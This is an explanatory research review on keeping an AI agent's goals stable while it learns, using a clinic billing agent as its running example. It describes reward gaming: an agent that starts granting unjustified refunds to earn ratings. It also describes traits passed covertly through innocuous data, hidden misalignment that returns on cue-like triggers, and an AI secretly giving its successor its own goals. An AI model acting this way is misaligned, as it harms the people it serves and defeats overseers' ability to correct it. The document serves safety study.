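One side effect of training can be predicted from a simple measurement. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied how training on a single new text affects a model's answers on other topics. They used the 1,320 texts in the Outlandish dataset, which range from plain facts to scrambled words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion" or "electrician". In each experiment, they added one text to 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data.

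One text said that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, human skin and polluted water. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and they measure it by how much more likely the keyword becomes in answer to unrelated prompts on the same theme:

priming = average over prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt).

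For example, if the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio for that prompt would be 100.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread to other answers, while more probable ones hardly did. The pattern held across three model families and appeared after a model had seen a text only three times. A filter can measure this probability with a frozen copy of the model, since that only requires predicting a word. It can therefore get some information about an update's effects without training on it.

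Sun and colleagues also found two ways to reduce priming. One is to make the surprising word less unexpected by rewriting the text to lead up to it through intermediate ideas. On 48 of the texts that caused the most priming, this cut priming by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in two other models. The other is to compute the changes that training would make to the weights, discard the largest 8% and apply the rest. This cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, and the model still remembered the text. The researchers found this method by accident and don't know why it works.

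A filter that rejected surprising texts would block much of the new information an agent most needs. These methods are better because the agent still learns the text. But using "vermilion" in the wrong place is a much smaller change than adopting a new final goal, and a text can change what a model prefers even if none of its words are surprising.

### Data with no visible sign

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers that generally behaved badly also passed on their bad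 behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how a model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, so that the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The part of this step that lies in the teacher's direction is proportional to

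Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So the step moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the data are about.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes a simple case. Two small networks, a teacher and a student, start with the same weights. Each has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns only to copy the teacher's meaningless outputs on random noise, yet it ends up recognising digits well above chance.

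Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can transmit a preference as well. They had a model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and discarded any paraphrase that another model judged not fully faithful. A student model trained on the rest chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases by a teacher without that preference. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was 18.1 points. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

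Subliminal learning is fragile, though. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open models fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods aren't public, so it is hard to say how far these findings apply there.

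Even if it is fragile, subliminal learning shows that a filter can't rely on reading the data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used training texts that seemed unrelated to the preferences they produced. Neither a keyword search nor a GPT-4o judge detected anything. The researchers then tried to imitate training without changing the model. They ran the texts through it, averaged its internal activity, and added a multiple of this average back in while the model answered questions about its favourites. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

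| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

This is close to applying an update and then undoing it. The predictions were good for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The reported results also somewhat overstate how good the predictions were, because the researchers reported the best result over a range of multiples. A working filter would have to pick the multiple without knowing the answer.

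Other checks have similar limits. In his digit network, Madl could predict how strongly a trait would pass from teacher to student by checking whether the student's first training step pointed in the teacher's direction. But none of the checks he could run before training was reliable for language models, and his later audits all missed one trait, sycophancy. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) traced a preference back to the training examples most responsible for it. This worked well for a preference for dogs in one model and less well for elephants, and it requires knowing which preference to look for.

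Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found a way around that requirement. They train the same model separately on several sets of data from one teacher and compare the changes to its weights. Each set teaches different skills, but the teacher's hidden trait should push the weights in the same direction every time. The method looks for directions in which the average change is large and varies little:

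û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary. Exaggerating this direction makes the model mention the trait in unrelated answers, so a person can see what it is. The method recovered hidden animal preferences without being told what to look for.

The method assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. Loving owls doesn't help anyone continue a list of numbers, but caring about billing may well help the clinic's agent do the accounts. The goal would then strengthen along with the skill, and the method might not be able to separate them.

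Most evidence for subliminal learning comes from teachers and students that began as the same model. Reports written by other copies of the clinic's agent are therefore riskier for it than they look. Checking who wrote a report, and how that author behaves, may be more useful than inspecting the report's contents.

### Reading what the agent kept

Filtering is easier if the agent stores what it learns as text. Suppose the clinic's agent reads 200 billing reports and writes one note: "Patients in debt often skip follow-ups, so call them first." The filter can read that lesson directly, which it couldn't do if the reports had changed the agent's weights instead.

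The filter can also test a note before accepting it. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes imagining situations in which an agent might use a memory and checking what difference the memory makes. These include tasks where it should help, tasks where it should change nothing, and risky cases where it might do harm. Since the model's weights stay the same, removing the note ends its influence, unless the agent has already written other notes based on it. Reading a text may also have fewer side effects than training on it. When Sun and colleagues put the Outlandish texts in the prompt, surprising keywords were much less likely to spread than after training.

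But a filter can read every note and still miss one that changes the agent's goals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave leading models records of past actions and the ratings they had earned, then tested them on new requests. The models often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved well until it gave an unjustified refund and got a high rating. It then began giving refunds to get good ratings. The record of that first refund was probably accurate, so a filter that looked only for false or malicious notes would have let it through.

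Telling the models to treat their memories only as reference cut the rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. The rate was zero when the models had no memories.

Text memories can also change as the agent rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can gradually alter a stored preference, and recommends comparing memories with a reliable record of the facts. The clinic's agent would therefore need to keep the original reports as well as its notes on them. Text is easy to copy, so a note that changes one agent's goals can quickly reach others.

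### Filters that block repairs

A filter that protects an agent's goals protects bad goals as well as good ones. If the clinic's developers had built an agent whose only goal was revenue, its filter would block training examples meant to add patients' welfare to its goals, and a more effective filter would make the developers' mistake harder to fix.

Nate Soares and colleagues addressed this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, although most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible agent doesn't deceive its developers, and it makes sure any new version of itself is corrigible too. The case for building such agents is that developers will probably get some goals wrong and can't know in advance which ones.

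Soares and colleagues examined one approach that makes the agent indifferent to correction. Say the agent expects a utility of 60 if its developers leave it alone and 10 if they shut it down. If shutdown comes with a bonus of 60 − 10 = 50, both outcomes are worth 60, and the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. But it has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. The researchers found no design that met all their requirements.

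Corrigibility also carries a risk, because an agent that accepts every correction is only as safe as whoever corrects it. A supplier who could pose as a developer could give the clinic's agent any goal. An agent that had thought its values through and endorsed them would have its own reasons to refuse. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Anthropic appears to believe that values are more robust and generalise better after substantial reflection. But an agent reflects with the values and judgement it already has, so an agent that already wants revenue may still endorse that goal after reflecting.

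In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models that had deliberately been given various flaws and trained them to be consistent with themselves. In one version, a model revised its own answers and was then trained on the revisions. The training usually reduced emergent misalignment and cheating on tests, but it usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove flaws that depend on how a question is worded and to strengthen those that are stable. Reflection involves more than consistency, but an agent that checks its values only against each other could entrench a stable flaw in the same way.

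Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it both to reflect and to accept correction. Anthropic writes there that if Claude disagrees with something in the document "after genuine reflection, we want to know about it". The version published in January 2026 also asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight, partly because training may have given it bad values that nobody has noticed. A filter built on these lines would block goal changes from users or documents but allow those Anthropic made by legitimate means.

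Such a filter has to identify where an update came from. Developers could sign their training data to prove that they sent it. But signed data could still carry traits the developers never noticed, especially if another copy of the same model helped write it.

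## Can training add knowledge to a model and leave its goals alone?

When the same billing reports contain useful facts and also push a model towards a new goal, a filter that accepts or rejects whole updates can't keep the facts without the push. Developers can instead train the model on all the reports and limit how the training changes it. Some methods come from research on catastrophic forgetting and were designed to protect old skills. Others target a single unwanted trait. In experiments, several of these methods preserve a model's good behaviour while only slightly reducing what it learns, though bad behaviour that seems to have gone sometimes returns in situations that resemble the training data.

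### Holding the weights in place

A developer could penalise every weight equally for moving away from its old value. When Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried this on networks that learned one task after another, the networks forgot the first task less but couldn't learn the second properly. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, penalises movement most in the weights that matter most to the old task. If θ* stands for the weights after the old task, training on the new one minimises

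L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where L_new is the error on the new task, λ sets how much the old task counts, and F_i is the importance of weight i. Each weight is in effect on a spring, and the important weights have stiffer springs. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual formula for importance:

F_i = E[ (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)² ].

This is large when a small change in the weight would make a big difference to the probability of the right answer y.

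Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0, and its error on the new task is ½(θ_1 − 1)² + ½(θ_2 − 1)², so training on that task alone would move both weights to 1. With λ = 1, the total is lowest when each weight is at 1/(1 + F_i). If the first weight has an importance of 9 and the second 0.25, the first moves only to 0.1 and the second moves to 0.8.

The penalty is an approximation to conditionalisation. If the right weights are treated as an unknown, what the network learned from the old data becomes its starting point for the new data:

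log p(θ | old and new data) = log p(new data | θ) + log p(θ | old data) − log p(new data).

Nobody can calculate the middle term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrower for more important weights. In one test, a network learned ten Atari games in turn, each scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. The network learned to play several games with the penalty, but without the penalty it forgot each game as it learned the next, so its total score stayed below 1.

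This works if some setting of the weights both adds the new knowledge and preserves the goals. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected that large networks would usually have such a setting, because many different settings perform equally well. But the penalty can't separate knowledge from goals if both depend on the same weights. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments, networks reused many of the same weights in the layers nearest the output, even when the tasks were very different. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* that the importance scores can also go out of date, because training calculates them once and then keeps changing the network.

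### Checking against old behaviour

A-GEM checks each training step against stored examples of what the model should still do. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, designed it for sequences of image tasks, but the stored examples could equally be harmful requests paired with good refusals. Let g be the gradient from the new data and g_ref the gradient from a random batch of stored examples. Each gradient points in the direction in which its error rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If g · g_ref is zero or more, the two lessons don't conflict and the step goes ahead. If it is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

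g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) g_ref.

Take a model with two weights, where g = (1, −3) and g_ref = (1, 1). Then g · g_ref = −2 and g_ref · g_ref = 2, so

g̃ = (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2).

With a step size of 0.1, the original gradient would have moved the weights by (−0.1, 0.3), cutting the error on the new data by about 1 and raising the error on the safety examples by about 0.2. The corrected gradient moves them by (−0.2, 0.2). This cuts the error on the new data by about 0.8, a fifth less than the original gradient would have, and leaves the safety error roughly unchanged. If g had instead been (−2, −2), directly opposite to g_ref, the corrected gradient would have been (0, 0) and the model would have learned nothing from that batch.

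A-GEM protects only the behaviour covered by its stored examples. If the clinic's examples are all about keeping patients' records private, a step that makes the agent care more about billing can pass the check. A-GEM also uses the average error over the batch, so a step can make one old behaviour worse if it improves another.

Dark experience replay, which Buzzega and colleagues proposed, goes further and pulls the model back towards its old answers. It stores some inputs x together with the raw scores z that the model gave each possible answer at the time, and minimises

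L_new(θ) + α E[ ‖z − h_θ(x)‖² ],

where h_θ(x) is the model's present scores and α sets the strength of the pull. Raw scores carry more information than the answer alone. In an image classifier, they show that a particular handwritten 2 looks a little like a 3. For the clinic's agent, they might show that it slightly preferred a phone call to a visit, so the penalty would react to a shift in that preference before any decision changed. The penalty would react in the same way if the agent had good reason to change. A stored answer about how many patients skip their appointments would keep pulling the agent back to last year's figure. Developers would therefore do better to store examples that depend on the agent's values and not on facts that may change.

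A KL penalty needs no stored examples. It discourages the model from answering differently from the original model θ_0:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ_0),

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities the two models give to each next word. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, and training raises this to 0.9. If everything else counts as one alternative, the divergence is

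0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

If the original model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.01, raising it to 0.9 produces a divergence of about 3.8, or 17 times as much. So the penalty is highest for the most surprising lessons, whether they concern facts or goals. Developers can calculate the penalty on the new training data or on unrelated neutral text. Using neutral text leaves the model freer to learn the new material and discourages changes elsewhere.

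### Lost safety training as forgetting

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this as forgetting in *Unforgotten Safety*. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school maths problems, on film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or on Python programming. Finally, they sent it harmful requests from three standard collections and had another model judge the replies. The attack success rate is the percentage judged unsafe.

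In a harder version of the experiment, 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful requests with compliant answers. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the score on the task itself. "Learning without forgetting", a method related to the KL penalty, keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to that of the safe model.

| Method | Maths, clean data | Maths, 10% harmful | Code, clean data | Code, 10% harmful |
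| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 76.7 / 22.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | not tested | 8.7 / 8.5 | not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 16.6 / 20.6 | 0.4 / 20.7 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 2.3 / 20.8 | 0.5 / 18.9 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.7 / 20.4 | 4.3 / 18.9 | 4.3 / 18.3 |

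After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, the model gave unsafe replies to two thirds of the attacks. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the rate was only 6.2%, but it rose to 78.3% when the researchers added harmful examples to the training data. Using dark experience replay with those harmful examples included kept the rate to 5.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the reviews.

Elastic weight consolidation was the weakest of these methods. It left the model unsafe after maths training and cut its coding score by more than half. A-GEM did very well on clean data and noticeably worse on harmful data. Harmful examples directly oppose the stored refusals, so the problem is no longer just forgetting. A-GEM is designed to keep each training step from doing further damage, but it doesn't repair damage that happens anyway, whereas dark experience replay keeps moving the model back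 toward its earlier behaviour.

The attack success rates for learning without forgetting are identical to the decimal place with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which may be a reporting error. When the researchers raised the harmful share of the maths data to 20%, the method's rate rose to 55.6%. Dark experience replay reached only 4.8% even with 30% harmful data. It also cut the rate after maths training in two other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma-2B.

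Some of this safety comes from refusing too much. After training on maths data with 10% harmful examples, the model with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replaying stored examples may have made it more likely to refuse requests that contain certain words. Alssum and colleagues measured refusals, which are weak evidence about final goals. The clinic's agent, for example, could refuse every request for a patient's private records and still have revenue as its only final goal.

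The older methods did worse on a longer sequence of preferences. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model six sets of preferences in turn, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They measured forgetting as the average change in score on the first five sets, from when the model had just learned each one to when it had learned all six. When a language model graded the answers, scores fell by 9.2 points with ordinary training, 11.8 with elastic weight consolidation, and 10.5 with GEM, a forerunner of A-GEM that needs more computation. With simple replay of old examples, they fell by 6.7.

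The paper's own method gained 1.3 points. It also replays old examples, but then splits each finished update into a part that overlaps with earlier updates and a part at right angles to them, and halves the overlapping part. This step and some noise removal accounted for most of the improvement. Unlike A-GEM, the method shrinks the overlapping part whether it would reverse an old lesson or reinforce it, which may be too cautious for an agent whose new experience confirms what it should care about.

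### Learning one trait but not another

All these methods protect whatever the model learned earlier. A developer who knows which new trait to keep out can target it directly. Selective generalisation means training a model to learn one trait but not another when the same data shows both. The clinic's old schedules, for example, might show both how to plan a busy day and a habit of booking visits because they pay.

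One such method, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model, during training only, to show the unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teaches a model both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

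This probably works because the instruction makes the unwanted trait more likely before any training on it. Training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next word in the training text, and the push on the model's raw score for that word is 1 − p. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, the push towards that word is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, so training on that word changes the weights little. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the model still learns those.

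To test this account, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work best as inoculations when they strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before training, which also fits the account.

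The method can also reduce emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write it but almost never gave broadly misaligned answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that requesting insecure code for a security course, as in the original experiment, worked as an inoculation because the request explains why the answer contains such code. Anthropic has used inoculation in production training, where an experiment cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that it cut emergent misalignment from cheating on tasks by 75–90%.

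Preventative steering supplies the unwanted trait inside the network. To find a direction for "evil", a developer runs the model with an evil instruction and with a helpful one, and takes the average difference in its internal activity. During training, the developer adds a multiple of this direction e to the activity h:

h → h + αe.

The added activity already provides the trait, so training is less likely to build it into the weights. The developer then removes the added activity before anyone uses the model.

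Concept ablation fine-tuning does the reverse. It finds directions in the network's activity that express the unwanted concept and removes them throughout training, so that the model has to learn the task without them. If the columns of Q are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others,

h → h − QQᵀh.

If the direction to remove is (0.6, 0.8) and the activity is (2, 1), the part of the activity along that direction has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing it leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment removed dimensions in much the same way, and the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. The method is therefore selective only if the task doesn't need the directions it removes.

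Inoculation adapters use weights to supply the trait. Riché and colleagues first train a small LoRA add-on, Δ_bad, on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second add-on, Δ_task, on the data that mixes both traits. During this training the model's weights are in effect

W + Δ_bad + Δ_task,

and the released model uses only W + Δ_task. The idea is the same as in inoculation prompting, but it also works for traits that no instruction can bring out. The clinic could train one add-on to care about billing, attach it while the agent learns from the billing reports, and then throw it away.

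### Comparing the defences

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared several of these methods in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 examples for each subject. They then asked it general questions to detect emergent misalignment, and questions on the subject to see whether it had learned what its data showed. They counted bad answers on the subject itself in a defence's favour, because a defence that prevents the model from learning these might also block useful learning.

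The table averages the results over the four subjects. The last two rows show the results with 5% extra data from ordinary, harmless conversations mixed in.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers on the subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
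| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary data, carefully selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty and steering nearly eliminated emergent misalignment but made the model learn less from its data. Inoculation prompting let the model learn but left most of the misalignment, though it worked better in a model with 32 billion parameters. Selected ordinary data best balanced learning with preventing misalignment, although the model gave more incoherent answers than it did with the KL penalty or steering.

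To select it, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted each ordinary answer d, and gave it the score

s_d = (L_mis(d) − L_aligned(d)) / (L_aligned(d) + ε),

where L is the average error per token and ε is a small number that keeps very short answers from dominating. An answer with errors of 1.5 for the misaligned models and 1.0 for the aligned one scores about 0.5, while one with errors of 2.1 and 2.0 scores only about 0.05. The researchers used the highest-scoring answers, leaving out refusals because these made the model incoherent. Such data gives the model a reason not to turn malicious, since a malicious model would predict it badly. It doesn't stop the model from learning anything in particular.

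The misaligned models came from the three other subjects, so the selection didn't depend on seeing the new data. But the developer still has to know roughly what kind of bad change to expect. For example, a clinic worried that its agent would start to favour revenue would first have to build agents that did.

In one of their separate tests of harmless learning, the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the swapped problems from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. The model learned nothing with the KL penalty, but the other methods barely affected its progress. The penalty's formula suggests that it would block this learning, because the original model assigned very low probabilities to the right answers.

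The penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it could barely use before. Accuracy rose from 0 to 44.6% with the penalty, slightly above the 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, so the model may have needed to change less of its existing behavior. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would interfere with real tasks.

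Steering, by contrast, failed when a smaller model learned maths by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones. Accuracy normally rose from 66.3% to 90.7%, but it ended at 66.0% with mild steering towards "evil" and 38.3% with stronger steering. Steering probably disrupts the model's search for good answers, which reinforcement learning depends on. With an instruction to be evil instead, accuracy reached 91.0%, and mixing in batches of ordinary data raised it to as much as 93.7%.

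Most of the fine-tuning results come from single runs, and there are few benign tests. The comparison also favours methods that limit all generalisation, because it treats the narrow behaviour as worth learning and its spread as something to avoid. Riché and colleagues point out that developers usually want a model to widely apply what it learns.

### Keeping the wanted trait

Riché and colleagues therefore used pairs of traits that both spread beyond the training data. In one of their nine setups, they trained a Qwen model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The wanted trait was speaking French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 unrelated conversations that another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. Other setups paired technical vocabulary with reckless financial advice, or capital letters with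 sycophancy. The models came from five families.

To combine results from the setups, they put each trait on a scale where 0 is its level before training. For the unwanted trait, 1 is its level after ordinary training on the mixed data. For the wanted trait, 1 is its level after training on clean data that shows only that trait. An ideal method would score 1 on the wanted trait and 0 on the unwanted one.

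No method was best at both suppressing unwanted traits and keeping wanted ones. The basic inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits most strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or steering. The researchers also tried adding gates, which learn when to turn the adapter down. One gated version kept about as much of the wanted traits as steering and suppressed the unwanted ones better. Another gave the two add-ons complementary weights, so that turning one down turned the other up. It kept about as much of the wanted traits as ordinary training, but suppressed the unwanted ones only about as well as steering. The KL penalty on neutral text did worst overall, even with the best of three strengths chosen for each setup.

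The adapters did better on average than inoculation prompting and steering, but results varied a lot between setups, and the uncertainty is too wide to say how much better. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the adapters, because the researchers used their first attempt at each adapter but, in some setups, chose the best of several versions of the rival methods. The adapter's content clearly mattered, since a random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as ordinary training, and one trained on an irrelevant trait helped much less than one trained on the right trait.

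One setup comes close to adding one kind of knowledge while keeping out another. The training answers were in French, enciphered by shifting each letter by an amount that depended on its position in the word. The model couldn't use the cipher on request, so instructing it to use the cipher didn't inoculate it. With any of the adapters attached, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though these training answers contained no ordinary French words. The clinic's problem is harder because learning how insurers pay and learning to care about payment are much less distinct than French and a cipher.

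### Traits that come back

A trait that no longer shows up in standard tests may still be in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations. When 20% of the data was insecure code, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when they were asked to answer as Python text, which resembled the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could show the same pattern.

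In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were poisoned fish dishes and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. Its misbehavior then depended on the context: it gave no misaligned answers when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. These mixtures used ordinary data that wasn't selected to counter misalignment, so the method that worked best for Kaczér and colleagues might do better.

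Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness because it teaches the trait together with a cue. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in a model they had inoculated against it. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions similar in form to the inoculation could also do this, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but didn't disappear, when the model trained on answers it had written or on answers that included reasoning.

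Inoculation adapters should be safer, because the cue is a set of weights that the released model doesn't have. In three setups where inoculation prompting left such triggers, Riché and colleagues found none from the basic adapter. They found a few weak triggers from the first gated version and several clear ones from the complementary version, so the versions that kept more of the wanted trait were also more likely to let the unwanted one return. An automated auditor searched for triggers in ten-turn conversations and found no new ones for the basic adapter or the first gated version. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a search can miss a trigger.

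An unusual situation could be such a trigger for the clinic's agent. An agent trained on billing reports and then tested on medical questions might put patients first in every test but go back to maximising revenue whenever a request looks like an invoice. Developers would need to test it with material that resembles the reports.

### Few tests of factual belief

These studies mostly measure task performance and style, such as whether a model solves maths problems, writes in French or refuses harmful requests. Few check whether the model's factual beliefs stay accurate. Even the Faroese questions test reading comprehension more than knowledge, because the answer is in the passage provided.

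Two studies use TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes answered these questions as accurately as the original GPT-4o, but the openly misaligned models in Betley and colleagues' earlier work had become less truthful. So a defence that hides misalignment can also preserve truthful answers, at least in ordinary contexts. Dubiński and colleagues tested the fish-recipe model without the fishing cues that made it misbehave, so its answers may be less reliable when those cues are present.

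Li and colleagues included TruthfulQA among their six sets of preferences, but in their main experiment the model learned it last. No later training could erode it, so their forgetting score doesn't cover it. For the other orders they tried, they reported averages over all the tasks.

Accuracy on well-known falsehoods also doesn't measure whether a model learns new facts with the right confidence. Buzzega and colleagues found that dark experience replay improved calibration compared with ordinary replay, but only in image classifiers. A suitable test for the clinic's agent would have it estimate how likely a patient in debt is to skip an appointment, where the right answer is 90%, and decide whether to book a visit when a phone call would do.

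## What does protecting a model's values do to its beliefs?

Developers can protect a model's values by changing its training data, as well as by limiting how training changes its weights. They can remove material that might alter the values, keep the material but label it as false, or train the model on invented claims that counteract it. Removing material mostly leaves the model ignorant of it. Labeling often fails because a model trained on texts that call a claim false can still come to believe the claim. Invented claims can give the model false beliefs, and if it only half believes them, its values may be damaged too.

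### Removing text about AI

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, including many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or attack people. When the model later plays an AI assistant, it might behave as it predicts an AI would. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the data and showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

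The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. The invented documents covered only some of these scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before and after further training as an assistant.

| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios | Covered scenarios, after assistant training |
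| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Removal helped, but much less than adding good examples, and most of its advantage disappeared after assistant training.

The filter was crude. It removed any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that mentioned an intelligent machine together with a negative word, such as "robot" and "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, including a news report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that advertised a free course on networking. The filtered model still averaged 48% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. But those tests cover skills such as school science, arithmetic and following instructions,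 so they are weak evidence of whether a model understands AI.

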